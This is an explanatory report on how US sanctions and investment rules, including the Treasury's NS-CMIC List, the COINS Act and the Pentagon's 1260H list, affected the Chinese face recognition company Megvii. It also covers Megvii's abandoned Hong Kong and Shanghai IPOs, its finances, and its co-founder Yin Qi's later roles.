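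The rule covers types of activity rather than named companies, so a US investor offered a stake in Megvii has to work out which category applies. A single qualifying system is enough to trigger the ban, even if Megvii also sells software for unlocking phones. If Megvii develops software intended for police camera networks that track the public, the ban probably applies. An investor who accepted Megvii's claim to make general-purpose products might decide that they only had to notify the Treasury. The programme received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), but there is no public information on whether any concerned Megvii.

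Congress gave the programme a statutory basis on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Its stated aims include preventing American money from supporting "surveillance states" and human rights abuses. The act also lets the president sanction companies with significant operations in China's surveillance technology sector, but Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) stresses that it does not require him to do so. The president does not appear to have used this power against Megvii or Huawei.

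On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules under the act that would ban US investment in Chinese companies developing any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Investors would no longer have to decide whether Megvii's software is meant for mass surveillance, because developing face recognition would be enough to trigger the ban. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

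*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reported that the proposal would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, and would apply only above $50,000. The NS-CMIC List would therefore remain the main restriction on buying a company's shares on an exchange. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final rules. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* says the current rules stay in force until the final rules are issued.

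### The Pentagon's list

The Defense Department keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which people often confuse with the Treasury's. It is called the 1260H list, after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it, and does not itself ban investment. Since 30 June 2026 the department has generally been unable to buy directly from companies on the list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Being on it also carries a reputational risk, according to Semafor's *Pentagon blacklists some of China’s biggest tech firms*. The Treasury's October proposal would ban investments in companies on the 1260H list that investors would otherwise only have to report. That could matter for Huawei, which designs chips as well as AI systems.

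The Pentagon added Beijing Megvii Technology to its list of Chinese military companies on 31 January 2024 and removed it on 7 January 2025, in a Federal Register (2025) notice that gave no reason. A company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, to qualify for the list, so the Pentagon may still believe that Megvii has links to the Chinese military.

The June 2026 version, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), also omits Megvii but names Huawei, SenseTime, Yitu, CloudWalk, Hikvision, Dahua and DJI. The stated grounds for Huawei are its holding company's affiliations with China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, and they do not mention Xinjiang.

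Megvii's removal did not affect its place on the Treasury's list. The Treasury does not appear to have taken either Megvii or Huawei off the NS-CMIC List by December 2026. The 2021 order sets no end date, but it allows the treasury secretary to lift the ban on a company when circumstances no longer justify it.

China's foreign ministry called the June 2026 Pentagon list discriminatory and said it "unreasonably suppressed" Chinese companies, according to Dawn's *Pentagon accuses BYD, Baidu, Alibaba of aiding China’s military* (2026). The complaint has some basis, because the Pentagon's published reasons are rarely more than a few lines about a company's official affiliations and omit the evidence for them. Companies can ask the department to reconsider but must supply detailed evidence of their own.

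## Megvii's attempts to sell shares to the public, 2019 to 2024

Megvii applied for an IPO in Hong Kong on 25 August 2019, six weeks before the US government blacklisted it. The application lapsed in February 2020. The company then applied to list in Shanghai, waited more than three and a half years for permission, and withdrew in late 2024. The blacklisting hurt the Hong Kong attempt, but it explains much less of the delay and withdrawal in Shanghai.

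### The Hong Kong application

Megvii hoped to raise between $500 million and $1 billion, according to The Standard. It would have been the first Chinese AI start-up to list, Yicai Global reported, and the company planned to spend the money on research, recruitment and a data centre. The lead underwriters were the American banks Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup.

Song, in *After aborted Hong Kong IPO, AI unicorn Megvii shifts to Shanghai’s Star*, reports that Megvii had raised $750 million in May 2019 from investors including Bank of China, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the Australian bank Macquarie and a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Revenue in the first half of 2019 tripled to 949 million yuan, while the net loss rose from 729 million yuan to 5.2 billion. Most of that loss was an accounting effect. Megvii counted its investors' preferred shares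 as debt, so it recorded a loss whenever their estimated value rose, even though no cash had left the company. Its operating loss for the same period was just over 115 million yuan, according to Biometric Update.

The blacklisting did not cover share sales, so the American banks could lawfully continue working on the offering. Goldman Sachs reportedly reviewed its role but does not seem to have announced a result. Megvii objected to the blacklisting, saying that Xinjiang had supplied only 1 percent of its 2018 revenue and even less since. Based on the 2018 revenue in its later accounts, 1 percent would be about 9 million yuan. Megvii's objection suggests the region mattered little to its income, but in making it the company conceded that it had done business there.

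By early November Megvii was discussing with its advisers whether to postpone the share sale, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AAStocks' *《新股消息》传人脸识别AI独角兽旷视科技研押後港IPO*. Its last funding round had valued it at $4 billion, and Bloomberg's sources thought that even $3.5 billion might be hard to achieve. These figures are the closest thing to a public estimate of what the blacklisting cost Megvii, but the sources were unnamed and no investor ever tested the price.

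Megvii still had questions to answer after meeting the exchange's listing committee on 21 November. Some concerned public complaints that it had not properly disclosed the risks from US sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (2019). An online campaign had been encouraging people to send such complaints. By early December the listing had slipped to 2020, TechNode (2019) reported.

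The exchange then let Megvii proceed, according to two unnamed sources in GlobalCapital's *US blacklisted-Megvii wins approval for Hong Kong IPO*. If they were right, the exchange did not regard the blacklisting as a bar to listing. But the application lapsed in February, six months after Megvii filed it. That month, Megvii told Song's publication, KrASIA, that the plan was still on track and that it could revive the application by submitting its 2019 accounts, but it never did. A few months later, it denied having given up on Hong Kong but confirmed that it was considering Shanghai.

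Megvii therefore abandoned the Hong Kong sale, although nobody had forbidden it. The blacklisting had put the company's valuation in doubt and prompted questions that took up some of the six months. The blacklisting was probably the main reason for the delay, though by February 2020 the pandemic would have made any share sale harder.

### The ethics committee

Megvii's Hong Kong prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, Schneider Electric's chief innovation officer, as a member of the company's AI ethics committee. He told IPVM that Megvii had approached him in mid-2019 and that he had declined "later in the year, before that committee was ever assembled".

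On this account, Megvii told investors in August 2019 that its ethics committee included a man who had not agreed to join. Megvii may have expected him to accept, and a start-up rushing to file could make that mistake honestly. But the error helped Megvii, because having a senior European executive on the committee was useful evidence for a face recognition company under suspicion over Xinjiang. The error also gives some support to those who complained to the exchange about the company's disclosures, although their complaints concerned sanctions.

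### The Shanghai application

In September 2020, Megvii began preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. CITIC Securities, the Chinese bank sponsoring the sale, gave the founders and executives the training in law, accounting and corporate governance that mainland rules require. In *China's Megvii kick-starts IPO on Shanghai's Star Market*, Tudor-Ackroyd described Megvii as looking for favourable policies and more receptive investors at home.

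Megvii filed its prospectus on 12 March 2021 and aimed to raise about 6 billion yuan ($924 million), according to Caixin Global (2021). *AI pioneer Megvii given go-ahead to list on STAR Market* (Zhang, 2021) reported that the largest share, 2.2 billion yuan, was for a basic research centre. Another 1.12 billion yuan was for connected devices that use image recognition, and the rest was for robots, sensors and working capital.

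Megvii's legal structure was unusual for a mainland listing. Its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, so it planned to sell Chinese depositary receipts, which are securities traded in mainland China that represent shares in a company incorporated abroad. The parent also controlled some of its Chinese businesses through contracts rather than ownership. Chinese technology companies have long used this arrangement, known as a variable interest entity, to take foreign money in industries where China limits foreign ownership. The parent's control depends on the contracts being enforceable. CITIC told investors that no Chinese court had published a ruling rejecting such contracts, but warned that a future court might reject them.

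The exchange questioned Megvii closely. One round of questions, which Megvii answered in its *审核问询函回复* (reply to the review inquiry letter), had seven headings: employees' economic rights, control by contract, who really controlled the company, revenue, profit margins, the accounting for research costs, and other matters. None of the headings mentioned the Entity List.

On 9 September 2021 the exchange announced that Megvii had passed its review (Dou, 2021, *Alibaba-Backed AI Unicorn Megvii Gets Go-Ahead for USD930 Million Shanghai IPO*). Observers took this as a sign that more companies with the same structure could list at home, according to Zhang's *Nod for VIE-structured Chinese AI developer Megvii to list on Shanghai’s Star*. Megvii then needed only the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, to register the offering.

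The commission never did so. Three months into the wait, the US Treasury banned Americans from buying Megvii's publicly traded securities. Megvii called the decision groundless, and Yicai Global's *US Decision to Blacklist Megvii Is ‘Groundless,’ Won’t Affect Operations* suggested that losing US investors might force the company to postpone the share sale. The loss was probably modest, since Megvii had gone to Shanghai to find domestic investors.

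Megvii's application was suspended in March 2023, and the exchange restarted it in July after the company updated its financial information, according to Liao (2023) in *Alibaba-Backed AI Startup Megvii Revives Shanghai IPO Dreams*. By November 2024 the application had been pending for more than 1,340 days. Megvii then cancelled the IPO, according to Strom in *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market*. The company attributed the decision to technology trends, industry conditions and its own strategy.

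### Megvii's account of the sanctions

The Shanghai filings contain the most detailed public account of how the Entity List affected Megvii's business, which CITIC wrote in letters recommending the offering. As sponsor, CITIC had a reason to play down bad news because it wanted the sale to succeed, but also a reason to leave nothing out because it had promised to compensate investors for losses caused by false statements.

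In its March 2021 letter, *关于 Megvii Technology Limited（旷视科技有限公司）首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2021), CITIC Securities stated that the listing had caused no material harm to the business. In the September version, it still saw no serious effect on ordinary sales or on finding customers, but added that the listing might limit purchases of foreign chips and servers, both for research and for delivering projects. It also expected some harm to advanced research, academic exchange with other countries and expansion abroad.

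The second version is more believable because it matches what the Entity List restricts. Megvii was exposed mainly in hardware, since it trained its models with its own software framework, MegEngine, but could not make its own processors. Neither letter quantifies these effects for any year, so the only numbers available are the company's general accounts. The table below gives them in millions of yuan, as reported by CITIC Securities in September 2021.

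| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | First half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 854 | 1,260 | 1,391 | 670 |
| Net loss | 2,800 | 6,639 | 3,327 | 1,865 |
| Loss excluding non-recurring items | 565 | 1,249 | 1,547 | 939 |
| Research and development spending | 606 | 1,035 | 999 | 593 |
| Cash used in operations | 747 | 1,591 | 1,033 | 690 |
| Inventory at end of period | 208 | 560 | 681 | 633 |
| Gross margin in main business | 62% | 43% | 33% | 34% |

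Revenue growth slowed from 47 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2020, Megvii's first full year on the blacklist. That was also the first year of the pandemic, and CITIC reported that some customers had reopened slowly, changed their orders or run short of cash. The accounts do not show how much the blacklist and the pandemic each contributed to the slowdown.

Megvii's Hong Kong and Shanghai figures come from separate sets of accounts that may count revenue differently, so comparing them does not give good evidence of a collapse. Megvii told Hong Kong investors that its revenue was 949 million yuan in the first half of 2019. Subtracting this from the 1,260 million yuan in the table leaves 311 million for the second half, when the blacklisting happened, but this more dramatic result is probably wrong.

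Megvii's inventory is more suggestive of an effect from the sanctions. It nearly tripled during 2019 and reached 794 million yuan in September 2020. CITIC attributed this partly to unfinished projects and partly to "strategic" extra purchasing, which it explained by how supply works in the industry. A company worried about losing access to foreign chips would stockpile in this way. Still, CITIC did not connect the purchases to the sanctions, and inventory had also grown almost sevenfold in 2018, before the blacklisting.

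### Why the Shanghai listing failed

US sanctions cannot fully explain Megvii's failure to list, because CloudWalk, a rival face recognition developer, listed under the same sanctions. Its shares began trading on the STAR Market in May 2022, five months after the Treasury's ban.

Yitu, which was also on the Entity List, withdrew its application to sell shares in Shanghai months before the Treasury's ban, so the ban cannot have been the cause. The exchange had suspended its review for three months in March 2021 at the request of Yitu and its sponsor, who wanted more time for checks, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai Star exchange*.

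The three companies differed in legal structure. CloudWalk is a mainland company and sold ordinary shares, while Yitu and Megvii had Cayman Islands parents and planned to sell depositary receipts. Three companies are too few to prove that this difference mattered, and Megvii's structure had passed the exchange's review. But according to Liao, only two companies had issued Chinese depositary receipts by July 2023, so the national regulator had few precedents and perhaps good reason to be cautious.

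Megvii's losses are a weaker explanation than they may seem, because the STAR Market accepts unprofitable companies and the exchange knew about the losses when it cleared the offering. Even so, Megvii's finances would not have reassured a regulator that was already hesitating over the structure. The net loss halved in 2020 because the preferred shares rose less in value, but the loss excluding non-recurring items grew by almost a quarter. By June 2021 Megvii had accumulated losses of 16.6 billion yuan, and a single customer, for a data park in the eastern city of Liaocheng, owed it 283 million.

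The mainland market then tightened sharply. On 27 August 2023 the securities regulator announced a policy that slowed new listings, and further rules followed in April 2024. *2024 年 A 股资本市场回望*, a review for the law firm Han Kun (张, 樊 and 吴, 2025), counts 785 IPO applications accepted across the mainland exchanges in 2022 and only 77 in 2024. On the STAR Market the number fell from 162 to 6. Megvii's application was one of many that ended, as withdrawals and other terminations on all the exchanges doubled to 423 over the same period.

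Companies that completed a STAR Market offering in 2024 were very different from Megvii, having earned an average profit of about 185 million yuan in the previous year. The tightening therefore explains well why Megvii's chances were so poor by 2024, but it cannot explain why the regulator had already left the application unregistered for almost two years before August 2023. Companies that won STAR Market approval in 2024, when conditions were far harsher, had waited an average of 470 days for the whole process.

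China's new data rules probably mattered less. In its second letter, CITIC added a warning that the Data Security Law and a Supreme People's Court ruling on face recognition could raise costs for Megvii's customers. But the exchange cleared the offering that same month, and the rules applied equally to CloudWalk.

Megvii's own explanation is too vague to test. Sun (2024), in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology*, gives a more concrete explanation for the timing. Megvii's co-founder Yin Qi became chairman of Lifan, a Shanghai-listed carmaker, on 11 November 2024. Exchange rules did not allow him to chair both companies, and Megvii had reportedly started to withdraw its application. But he probably would not have taken the job if he had expected Megvii to list soon, so his move looks more like a result of the stalled IPO than its cause.

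The regulator does not appear to have explained the delay. Megvii's unusual structure and heavy losses most likely held up the application until the market closed to companies like it. Sanctions may have added to the regulator's doubts, but no public evidence shows that they did.

Listing might not have solved Megvii's problems. *云从科技集团股份有限公司关于2024年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025), CloudWalk's reply to questions from the exchange, shows that the company's revenue fell 37 percent in 2024 to 398 million yuan, less than a third of Megvii's 2020 revenue. Its gross margin dropped by 16 percentage points to 36 percent, and its four largest customers were all new that year. CloudWalk was also under US sanctions, so its decline does not show how a face recognition company would have fared without them, but it does suggest that Megvii had reason to cite industry conditions.

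### Megvii and Yin Qi since 2024

Yin had prepared his move for months. In July 2024 Lifan announced that a company he controlled would buy shares from the carmaker Geely's technology group. The purchase made him Lifan's second-largest shareholder. Megvii replaced him as legal representative with his co-founder Tang Wenbin. Lifan has since renamed itself Qianli Technology, and Yin has also become chairman of StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large AI models.

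His role at these companies does not bring them under the US measures against Megvii, which apply to companies by name or ownership, not by who runs them. Qianli or StepFun could still decide to warn investors that their chairman's link to a blacklisted company is a risk. No such disclosure has come to light.

In 2025 Megvii dismantled its offshore ownership structure. This removed one likely obstacle to a mainland listing, since a Chinese parent company could sell ordinary shares, as CloudWalk did. The Treasury's ban names only the Cayman Islands parent, so it might not cover shares in a mainland company with a different name.

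Megvii does not appear to have applied for another IPO. As a private company, it publishes no regular accounts, so little is known about the size of its business in 2026. Its last detailed public figures cover the period to June 2021, when it had 2,884 employees. Sun reported in 2024 that Megvii was preparing to move into smart cars, where it could use its experience with sensors and robots and might sell to the carmaker that Yin now runs.
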